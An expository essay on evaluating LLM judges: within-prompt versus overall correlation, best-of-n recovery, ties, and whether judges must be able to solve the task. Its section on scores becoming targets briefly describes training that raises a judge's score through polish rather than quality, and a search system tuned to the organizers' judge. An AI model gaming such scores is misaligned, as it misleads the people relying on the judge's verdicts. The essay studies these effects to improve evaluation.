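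A judge's scores can correlate strongly with quality even if the judge picks the worse answer to every prompt. In this invented example, it scores two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one.

| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 8 | 9 |
| Easy | B | 9 | 8 |
| Hard | A | 2 | 3 |
| Hard | B | 3 | 2 |

Across all four answers, two to an easy prompt and two to a hard one, the judge's scores correlate with quality at about 0.95, yet for each prompt the judge scores the worse answer higher. The correlation is high because the judge correctly scores the answers to the easy prompt higher than the answers to the hard one, but nobody has to choose between answers to different prompts.

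To see where the 0.95 comes from, split each number into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The averages are 8.5 and 2.5 for both quality and score, so they match perfectly. The deviations are all half a point, and those for quality and score always have opposite signs. The averages add 9 to the covariance and the deviations subtract 0.25, while both add to the variance:

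*r* = (9 − 0.25) / (9 + 0.25) ≈ 0.95

The correlation between the deviations alone is the within-prompt correlation, which here is −1.

### Choosing the best of four answers

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference between the two correlations on real answers. The task was best-of-*n* selection, which means generating *n* answers to one prompt and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores for the same answers. The main result is the recovery rate, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

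recovery = (average quality of judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of best answers − average quality of random choices)

The overall correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27 and the recovery rate was 21%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Most of the variance was between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores), so agreement about which prompts had good answers raised the overall correlation without helping the judge choose between answers to the same prompt.

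If scores and quality are normally distributed within each prompt, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, *r*. An answer that scores *s* standard deviations above average then has an expected quality *r* × *s* standard deviations above average, so picking the top-scoring answer gains, on average, *r* times as much quality as picking the highest-quality one. Landesberg's results for five judges on 500 of the prompts come close to this.

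| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Two common ways of improving the overall correlation do not make a judge better at selecting the best answer. One is to rescale its scores to match the reference scores more closely. If the rescaling preserves the order of the scores, the top answer stays the same. When Landesberg tried this on the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. The other is to validate the judge on a set that includes obviously bad answers. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from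 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the four reasonable answers apart.

The 21% figure may not be typical of GPT-5. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset and does not say who or what assigned them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used a very similar benchmark with GPT-5's own scores as the reference, so a model probably assigned Landesberg's reference scores too. If that model was GPT-5, it is odd that GPT-5 agrees with the scores so much less than GPT-5.2 does. GPT-5 also had a recovery rate of 80% in a small test on 40 of the prompts. The difference between the two correlations does not depend on these scores, though. It also appeared on 512 mathematics problems with objectively right or wrong answers, where the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

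### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, and ties are broken at random. It used only about 20 different scores, which Landesberg considers a major cause of the low recovery. But in Landesberg's simulation, cutting a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. A likelier cause is that the judge used just a few of its 20 scores for answers to the same prompt.

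On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to choose the better answer rather than score each one separately cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. The separate scores had tied on 3,662 of these pairs even though the reference scores differed. GPT-5's pairwise verdicts on those pairs were right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect differences that its separate scores did not show.

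The advantage disappeared when Landesberg had judges choose among four answers by comparing every pair. Recovery fell from 26% with separate scores to 12% with pairwise verdicts for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are a reason to validate a judge with the format and number of answers it will be used with.

### Ranking models

Ranking models is in one respect easier than choosing answers, because averaging over many prompts removes most of the random error. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had open models judge pairs of answers to mathematics problems. Even judges with only 7 to 9 billion parameters favoured the more accurate model in over 90% of pairs of models. But the larger judges were still of little use for choosing answers, since the answers they chose were on average at most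 0.9 percentage points more accurate than those of the better model alone.

Both results probably occurred because the judges tended to prefer the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong. When only the weaker model was right, they often identified the correct answer less than 20% of the time.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both are right on 40, only the stronger is right on 30, and only the weaker is right on 10. A judge that always prefers the stronger model's answer ranks the models correctly and picks the right answer on 30 of the 40 questions where only one model is right. But its choices are right on 70 questions overall, the same number as the stronger model gets alone, while a perfect judge's choices would be right on 80.

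An overall correlation seems an inadequate check even when the goal is to rank models, though Landesberg suggests it may be enough. In the example with the easy and hard prompts, suppose model A wrote both A answers and model B wrote both B answers. Model B is better, with an average quality of 6 against 5, but the judge gives A an average of 6 and B an average of 5. When every model answers the same prompts, agreement about the prompts cancels out of the comparison. Comparing the judge's average score for each model with that model's average outcome would be better evidence.

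### Training on a judge's scores

Training also depends on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. In GRPO, a common training method, a model writes several answers to a prompt and a judge scores them. The method then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They compared a true-or-false verdict on each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. To measure the trained models' performance, they had GPT-OSS-120B grade the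 models' answers to test questions.

GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on its ratings gave better results in seven of eight comparisons. Training on ratings probably worked better because they produced fewer ties. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a judge's verdicts does not always match their usefulness. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because across both judges ratings gave better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, and a result at least that good would occur by chance 23% of the time.

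In their other two experiments, however, better judging mostly went with better training results. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best overall judgment quality and the best training results in 12 of 16 settings. Judging all the rubric criteria in one request lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave better training results in only 6 of 16. Accuracy therefore seems useful for predicting how well a judge will work in training, as long as users also check for ties.

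The same study tested best-of-*n* selection without training. The chosen answers beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 4 answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 40 is 2.16, so a judge with the same within-prompt correlation throughout would gain about 2.1 times as much with 40 answers. The observed ratio was 2.2, close to this prediction, so the growth does not mean that the judges chose better when they had more options.

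Judges were less dependable on unfinished answers. In another test, the judge scored partial answers and the model continued only the most promising ones. Llama 3.1 8B's final scores on science questions ranged from 40.5 to 54.8 with this method, compared with 55.1 when the model simply wrote one answer.

### When another model grades the outcome

These gains are only as meaningful as GPT-OSS-120B's grades. If the judge and the grader both like a confident tone, choosing confident answers will raise the grade whether or not the answers are better. Suppose that

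judge's score = *Q* + *B* + *e*₁

grader's score = *Q* + *B* + *e*₂

where *Q* is quality, *B* is the bias they share, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are separate random errors. If all four are independent and normally distributed, selecting high scores raises *Q* and *B* in proportion to their variances, so

share of the measured gain that is real = Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*B*))

If the two variances were equal, half of the 17.2 points would be bias. A larger test set would not reveal this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

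One comparison suggests that model family is not the main source of the shared bias. GPT-OSS-20B belongs to the same family as the grader, so a family bias should have favoured it. But models that revised their answers using feedback from the judges gained more from Qwen3-30B's feedback than from GPT-OSS-20B's in every comparison. This does not rule out a bias that most language models share. The judges and the grader also had rubrics written for each question, which most questions to a chatbot lack.

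Using human graders can keep the grading independent of the judge. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study that trained a model on an LLM judge's feedback about safety, then measured how harmless people considered the trained model and how often they preferred its answers.

Researchers can also plant errors, so that they know which text is worse before anyone grades it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, did this for research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report. A language model inserted one error into a record of the agent's work or into its report, and two people checked that the error was there and that the original did not contain it. The benchmark has 472 pairs, each with an original and its altered version. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

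The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with errors in reasoning, 54.5% with errors in tool use, and 47.5% with errors in the report. A tie counts as a failure, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning pairs, probably because it nearly always gave both versions the same score. Judging one step at a time instead of the whole record raised GPT-5.4's success on reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7%.

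The judge succeeded even less often when it had to pick the original from a set that also contained four to seven flawed versions. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the original had to outscore every flawed version instead of just one. The planted errors were also deliberately small, whereas answers that a model generates separately may differ more. Still, a judge that cannot detect a single unsupported claim is poorly suited to selecting the best-supported report.

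### When a score becomes a target

A score that predicts quality in existing texts may stop predicting it once a model is trained to raise the score. In an invented example, a judge's score is the sum of a summary's quality and its polish.

| Summary | Quality | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing summary 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Existing summary 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Existing summary 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
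| Summary after training | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Score and quality correlate perfectly among the existing summaries because careful writers produced both quality and polish. But training rewards anything that raises the score, and polish may be easier to add than accuracy. A score of 13 went with a quality of 7 before training and now goes with a quality of 4. If the model's summaries were like summary 2 before training, training has raised their score by four points and lowered their quality by one. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a measure that correlates with the outcome but makes the outcome worse.

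Best-of-*n* selection carries less of this risk because it only chooses among answers that the model would have written anyway. The top score tends to overestimate the answer's quality. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the highest-scoring of 40 answers would be 2.16 standard deviations above average in score but only 0.65 above average in quality, which is still an improvement. Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes, for example if the highest scores go to answers that exploit a flaw in the judge.

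Landesberg and Narayan show that this relation can change even when the prompts stay the same. They used one system's answers to fit a conversion from a judge's scores to GPT-5's scores, then applied it to four other systems. The conversion worked for three, but overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence that a judge's errors depend on which system wrote the answers, though nobody had trained the unhelpful system to raise the judge's scores.

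Thomas and colleagues describe a 2024 competition for search systems in which the organizers used an LLM judge called UMBRELA. Two researchers knew this and submitted a system that reordered its search results according to UMBRELA's own output. The system rated well, and its results may have been good, but the rating was not independent evidence of that.

Neither case shows how quickly a judge's predictions become less accurate during ordinary training. The gains Zhang and colleagues reported kept growing up to 40 answers, but a bias shared by the judge and the grader would have hidden any decline in real quality.

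Landesberg and Narayan propose rechecking the relation between judge scores and real outcomes for every new system, using a small sample of those outcomes. If the converted scores predict an average outcome of 0.70 and the sample averages 0.62, the scores are 0.08 too high, and the user should refit the conversion or stop relying on it. This check tests only the average. Overestimates of some answers can cancel out underestimates of others, so the average can be accurate even if the judge fails to pick the best answer to a given prompt.

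### Outcomes outside the text

The most independent outcomes are events that no rater decides. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether a judge could predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and counts how many buy or sign up. Google's Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions from 330 real tests and chose the likely winner of each.

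The judge's kappa with the actual winners was 0.14, slightly better than chance. On the tests with statistically significant results, it was 0.11, and its interval included zero. Raw accuracy would have been misleading because the new version won 76% of the tests in the collection. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another (kappas of 0.74 to 0.88) much more than with the outcomes (about 0.2).

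The judge did better on the half of the tests where its repeated votes leaned clearly one way, with a kappa of 0.31 on significant results, but Dooskin chose that cut-off after seeing the data. A stricter rule, which accepted only unanimous votes, did no better than chance on 33 new tests (kappa −0.10). The verdicts were still repeatable, since an earlier run had included 31 of those tests and given the same verdict on every one.

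The mostly negative results are more credible because Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells this kind of prediction. Fifteen human experts also did no better than chance, although they agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.53), so the results do not show that the judge is worse than people at assessing web pages. Screenshots may contain too little information to predict what visitors will do. The results are a reason not to replace A/B tests with this judge, but they are weak evidence about whether it can recognize a clear or persuasive page.

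User behaviour can also make a judge look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues warn that a measure of relevance might agree with people's clicks because both respond to key terms in a page's title, even if neither tracks relevance. They prefer the opinion of the person who needed the information, and they say search researchers have done relatively little to close the gap between their measures and what searchers want. In one earlier study they describe, an LLM judge's labels matched the searchers' own labels more often than hired human raters' labels did.

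## Whether a judge must be able to do the task

A judge may pick the wrong answer because it does not know the right one. Kocmi and Federmann, who used language models to score translations, treat ability as a reason to trust a judge, since a model that can translate may be able to tell good translations from bad. Chehbouni and colleagues, who quote them, treat a lack of ability as a reason for doubt, maintaining that a model's performance on a task may affect its content validity as a judge of that task. Either view could be right even if the other is wrong. For example, every good translator might judge translations well even if some people who cannot translate judge them just as well.

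Chehbouni and colleagues mention the view that comparing answers is easier than producing them, so a judge could be valid even in mathematics, factual accuracy and safety, where models have known weaknesses. They then state their own position without arguing for it or explaining why a judge's ability to do the task should matter.

### A reconstruction of the argument

For a judge of correctness, the missing argument might go like this:

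1. The judge has content validity only if its verdicts depend on whether an answer is correct.
2. They can depend on this only if the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.
3. Telling them apart takes the knowledge and skill needed to produce a correct answer.
4. A model that performs badly at the task lacks some of that knowledge or skill.
5. So the verdicts of such a model depend on correctness only in part, and on other things, such as fluency or a confident tone, for the rest.

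The conclusion describes construct underrepresentation. Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, but steps 3 and 4 have counterexamples.

A judge can sometimes recognize a correct answer without the knowledge needed to produce one. A clerk who has never studied chemistry can mark a multiple-choice chemistry paper with an answer key. But if the paper asks for written answers and a student writes "table salt" where the key has "sodium chloride", the clerk needs to know some chemistry to mark it correctly.

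Someone can do a task badly and still have the knowledge needed to judge it. A critic who cannot write novels may have no gift for inventing plots, but reading someone else's novel does not require one. Likewise, a model may fail at a long calculation because of one slip and still know enough to spot a slip in someone else's calculation.

Fluent speakers who miss errors are a problem for Kocmi and Federmann's inference. Someone who would never write "the the" can easily read past it in a colleague's draft, despite having all the knowledge needed to notice the error.

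### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

Solving accuracy is how often a model gives the right answer when it does the task itself. Judging accuracy is how often it gives the right verdict on someone else's answer. For a single question, let *s* = 1 if the model solves it and *j* = 1 if the model judges it correctly, with 0 for failure. Three different claims are then easy to confuse:

- Ability is necessary if a judge does no better than chance on questions it cannot solve: P(*j* = 1 | *s* = 0) equals the chance rate.
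- Ability is sufficient if a judge is always right on questions it can solve: P(*j* = 1 | *s* = 1) = 1.
- Ability is evidence if a judge is right more often on questions it can solve: P(*j* = 1 | *s* = 1) > P(*j* = 1 | *s* = 0).

A judge that is right on 80% of the questions it solves and 65% of the others satisfies only the claim about evidence. Another version of that claim is that models with higher solving accuracy have higher judging accuracy. This could be true even if solving a question made no difference to how accurately a given model judged it.

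### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They made 350 pairs from these, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts counted as a failure. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

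The researchers also had four of the models answer the questions themselves.

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
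| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(For Llama's solving accuracy in mathematics, the paper prints 63.3%, which is not a whole number of the 56 mathematics questions. It seems to have exchanged this figure with the one for reasoning.)

Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge these pairs is highly correlated with the ability to solve the problems. The overall figures support this, though they cover only four models, but the figures by subject do not. All four models were better at judging than solving in mathematics, and better at solving than judging in coding. Coding was Gemini's best subject as a solver and its worst as a judge. The overall percentages for judging and solving are similar partly because these differences cancel out. They are also not on the same scale, since many of the questions were multiple-choice with up to ten options and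 a guess would rarely solve them.

The benchmark also shows that judges do worse on questions they answer inconsistently. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's judging accuracy was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on its own pairs (56.6%) than on Claude's (53.9%), but the other models also scored lower on Claude's pairs. Claude beat GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and lost to it by 9.1 on Claude's. If Claude's pairs are harder by the same amount for both models, the average penalty for judging one's own answers is half the sum of those gaps, or 8.4 points. This need not mean that the models recognized their own writing, because each set contains only questions that its author sometimes got wrong.

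### Problems that a model solves and misjudges

The ability to solve a problem does not guarantee that a model will judge answers to it correctly. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, eight of them specially trained as judges, on pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (university-level questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Averaged over the three sets, the models misjudged between 13.9% and 37.3% of the problems they had solved, according to the paper's detailed results. The main text gives a slightly narrower range, 14.9% to 35.2%.

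Their figures also reveal how the judges did on problems they had not solved. If *S* is solving accuracy, *J* is judging accuracy and *g* is the share of solved problems that the model misjudged, then

P(*j* = 1 | *s* = 0) = (*J* − *S*(1 − *g*)) / (1 − *S*)

For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU-Pro, this is (0.709 − 0.727 × 0.755) / 0.273 ≈ 0.59. The table gives the averages for all 12 models, where chance is 50%.

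| Problems | Judged correctly when solved | Judged correctly when not solved |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 57% |
| GPQA | 63% | 46% |

In all three sets, a judge that can solve a problem is more likely to judge answers to it correctly. Whether it must be able to solve the problem depends on the subject. On the science questions, judges that did not know the answer did about as well as chance, while in mathematics they were right about three times in four. The mathematics figure is rough, because the best solvers left very few problems unsolved, but Tan and colleagues' judges also did well at judging mathematics compared with solving it. A judge can often spot an algebra mistake by reading the solution, but it needs to know the subject to recognize a false statement about a protein.

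This supports a limited version of Chehbouni and colleagues' claim. A judge's content validity can vary from question to question within one test. The verdicts partly reflect correctness on the easier science questions, but they reflect something else on questions beyond the judge's ability. A single accuracy figure does not show which questions belong to each group.

The model had probably solved some of the misjudged problems by luck. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 32% of them. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, it knew about 9% of the answers and guessed another 23% correctly. Even if it judged perfectly when it knew the answer and tossed a coin otherwise, it would have misjudged about 35% of the problems it had solved, compared with the actual 44.5%. Luck cannot explain the results in mathematics, where answers are hard to guess and the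 same model misjudged 33.7% of the problems it had solved.

In one of these problems, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point on the graph of *y* = *f*(*x*). Substituting gives *f*(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own but, like the fluent speaker, did not use that knowledge when judging. It approved an answer that halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and rejected the answer that gave (8, 2).

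Sun and colleagues then trained this model to solve each problem before giving its verdict. They could reward it for a correct solution, a correct verdict, or both. The second column covers a wider range of problems than the third.

| Reward in training | Judging accuracy | Solved problems misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
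| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only solutions made the model a worse judge, so practice at solving does not automatically improve judging. But adding a reward for the solution to the reward for the verdict improved judging by a further 3 points and reduced the misjudged share by 9.3. Because this result comes from an experiment, it is better evidence than any correlation that solving can help judging, but the experiment used one small model.

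### Weak correlations across questions

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They had 11 models answer 100 questions in each of 21 tasks, then judge three generally weaker models' answers to the same questions. The judge saw one answer at a time and called it correct or incorrect.

Models that solved more questions generally judged better. This link initially seemed much stronger at the level of individual questions. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score for identifying correct answers was 88.8% on questions it had solved and 32.7% on the rest.

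That difference is mostly misleading. The questions that a strong model gets wrong are usually ones that weaker models get wrong too, so few of the answers to them were correct. Suppose that a judge calls every answer correct. If a share *p* of the answers are correct, its F1 score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 89% when 80% of the answers are correct and 33% when 20% are. Such a judge could therefore get almost exactly Llama's two scores without assessing any of the answers.

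The judges tended to be lenient. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, and on a writing task it was 23 to 36 points higher. A lenient judge is right about nearly every correct answer, whether or not it could have solved the question, so only its verdicts on incorrect answers test what it knows.

Lin and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it correctly, holding constant whether the answer was correct. Across 11 models and three datasets, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5. They conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to solve.

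A low correlation between solving questions and judging answers to them correctly does not by itself show that a judge need not be able to do the task, because the two accuracies limit how high the correlation can be. If a model solves 95 of 100 questions and judges 80 correctly, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.46, even if the model misjudges every question it fails to solve.

| | Judged correctly | Misjudged | Total |
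|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Not solved | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The correlation is

(80 × 5 − 15 × 0) / √(95 × 5 × 80 × 20) ≈ 0.46

No other arrangement with the same totals gives a higher correlation. Yet ability is strictly necessary in this example, since the model misjudges every question it fails to solve. This ceiling may partly explain low correlations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the strongest models solved almost all of them. (Partial correlations have a somewhat different ceiling, which also depends on how often the judged answers are correct.) The ceiling is a poor explanation where solving and judging accuracy are closer together. With 75% of questions solved and 80% judged correctly, it would be 0.87, but the partial correlations on MMLU-Pro were all between 0.13 and 0.29.

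### Comparing models and comparing questions

Sun and colleagues describe solving ability as a bottleneck for judging, while Lin and colleagues describe the two as nearly independent, but their data differ much less than their conclusions. Sun and colleagues' judges always chose between a right and a wrong answer, so leniency (a tendency to call answers correct) could not affect the results. The correlation between solving and judging a problem, calculated from their published percentages, still lies between −0.02 and 0.32 for all 12 models on all three problem sets. Leniency therefore does not explain the weak correlations that Lin and colleagues found.

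But across the 12 models, average solving accuracy and average judging accuracy correlate at 0.90. This can happen even if, within each model, success at solving is unrelated to success at judging. Suppose that is true of two models, one of which solves 90% of problems and judges 90% correctly, while the other solves 50% and judges 60% correctly. Solving accuracy then perfectly predicts which model is the better judge, but it doesn't help a user decide which of that model's verdicts to trust. The same distinction applies to judges' scores, which can correlate with quality across prompts but not within them. The correlation across models is also weak evidence that solving ability is what makes models judge well, because stronger models are better at many things.

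Testing a model only once on each question probably makes the correlation between solving a question and judging answers to it look weaker than it is. A model that solves a problem half the time may, by chance, succeed when it answers and fail when it judges. If two attempts at solving the same problem correlated at 0.5, and so did two attempts at judging it, then by Spearman's formula an observed correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a true one of 0.4. Researchers could check this by having each model solve and judge every question several times.

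### What a reference answer changes

When Sun and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer, average judging accuracy rose to between 92.6% and 96.5% for the six models with about 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B could solve fewer than half of the science questions, but its accuracy in judging answers to them rose from 56.3% to 92.8%. For questions with a definite answer, then, a judge does not have to be able to do the task if it is given the correct answer.

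The six models with about 7 billion parameters reached only 82.6% to 91.5%. When given the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B judged 94.1% of mathematics problems correctly but only 75.2% of science questions. Evidently, either comparing an answer with a key also takes some ability, or the model sometimes relied on its own reasoning instead of the key.

If no reference answer is available, the judge can write one. Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, and the partial correlation between solving and judging rose by about 0.35 on average. It exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. They recommend the method partly because it makes solving accuracy a good guide to judging accuracy. However, a judge that compares answers with its own will almost inevitably be right when its own answer is right, and it will reject correct answers whenever its own is wrong. On MMLU-Pro,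 the method beat ordinary judging only for models that solved more than half the questions.

Even so, some judges would do better if they solved the problem first. When exactly one of two answers is correct, a judge that solves the problem and picks the answer matching its own will judge correctly at least as often as it solves correctly. Four of Sun and colleagues' 12 models judged less accurately than they solved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, solved 69.6% of the problems but judged only 64.2% correctly.

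In many judging tasks, the judge is given something to check the text against. In the bridge repairs example, the article gives the cost, so the judge can notice the error without knowing anything about the city's finances. A judge that writes good summaries could still miss the error if it didn't check the article.

### Bar examination candidates as graders

Even with a reference answer, a judge has more to decide when the answers are essays. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, tested eight models as both candidates and graders. The models and 42 people preparing for the Thai bar examination answered three questions, and examiners marked the answers without knowing that any candidate was a model. These eight models and 18 others then graded 15 of the answers, using the official answers and the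 grading regulation. Three examiners, A, B and C, graded the same 15.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that a model's exam result does not predict how it behaves as a judge. Their measure is the judge's average correlation with B and C minus its correlation with A, who disagreed with the other two about some answers. This shows whether a judge agrees more with A or with B and C, but not how well it grades, since a judge that agreed perfectly with all three examiners would score zero. The last column of the table gives a simpler measure, the judge's average correlation with all three.

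| Model | Examination result (out of 30) | B and C minus A | Average correlation with examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 20 | +0.14 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | +0.05 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 | +0.07 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 12 | +0.22 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 11 | −0.29 | 0.48 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | +0.26 | 0.55 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 9 | +0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | +0.36 | 0.49 |

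On the simpler measure, the three best candidates were also the three best graders, and the correlation between grading performance and examination results was 0.68. With eight models and 15 answers, this is only suggestive, but it points the opposite way from the paper's conclusion. GLM-5 graded nearly as well as GPT-5.4 Pro despite getting little more than half as many marks in the examination, perhaps because the official answer made up for what it did not know.

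The disagreement between the examiners had little to do with legal ability. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the case. Examiner A gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while B and C gave them 6 to 8. The regulation does not specify how serious such an omission is, so a grader who knew the law and had the official answer still could not determine which marks were right. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all noticed the omission every time and gave marks between 5.5 and 7.

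### Small models as judges

Stephan and colleagues found that small judges could usually tell which of two models was more accurate, but not which of two answers was correct. This complicates the idea that a judge must be as capable as the model it judges, which would make small models of little use as judges.

Training can make a small model a better judge. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% with an ordinary prompt, and a version trained to judge scored 53.4%. The trained version scored higher in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but both versions scored 33.3% in coding.

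Tan and colleagues also tested reward models, which output a numerical score instead of a written verdict. One based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, close to the 64.3% of the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They take this as a sign that a specialized verifier built from a weak model could judge a stronger one. But the comparison favours the reward model because it scores each answer separately. Its verdict therefore cannot change with the order of the answers, and guessing would give it 50% instead of 25%. In coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

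Small models varied widely as graders of the Thai essays. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, had an average correlation of 0.65 with the three examiners, higher than GPT-5.4 Pro's. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini's scores correlated negatively with those of two of the examiners. In its explanations, it regularly noted that an answer's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but it gave high marks anyway because the conclusion was right. A test of its legal knowledge would not reveal this failure to apply the grading scale.

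### General ability and safety judging

Developers often choose a judge because it does well on general benchmarks, but success at the task being judged is a better basis for the choice. Alloula and colleagues compared the accuracy of their 13 safety judges with the same models' scores on tests of general knowledge, multilingual knowledge, instruction following and safe behaviour. They conclude that a model's capabilities do not indicate how well it judges safety.

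With only 13 judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relation could easily have gone undetected. A strong relation is unlikely because the judges' performance on one safety dataset hardly predicted their performance on another. If performance on two datasets is uncorrelated, no third measure can correlate at more than 0.71 with both, because the squares of its two correlations cannot add up to more than 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was among the worst judges on the multilingual prompts and the best on the English prompts about recent slang and events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese.

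These results are evidence against using general benchmarks to choose a safety judge. They are weaker evidence about the argument from task performance, because a safety judge does not assess answers to examination questions. Lacking relevant knowledge did matter. The short explanations of unfamiliar terms brought Cohere's Command A and Llama 3.1 70B close to the level of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

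### Choosing a judge by its solving accuracy

A model's accuracy at solving the task is a reasonable first filter for choosing a judge when the questions have definite answers, no reference answer is available, and the candidate judges differ greatly in ability. It is much less useful for choosing between similar models. In Sun and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved more problems than Qwen2.5-32B (69.6% against 64.5%) but judged fewer correctly (64.2% against 66.7%). CompassJudger-2-7B, which was trained as a judge, solved only 46.9% but judged 63.6% correctly.

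High accuracy at solving a task does not show whether a judge is too lenient, uses the whole scale or applies the user's standard, and accuracy in one subject should not be assumed to hold in another. Solving accuracy is undefined for qualities such as fluency, which have no right answer. In all these cases the user has to test the judge on examples with known verdicts.

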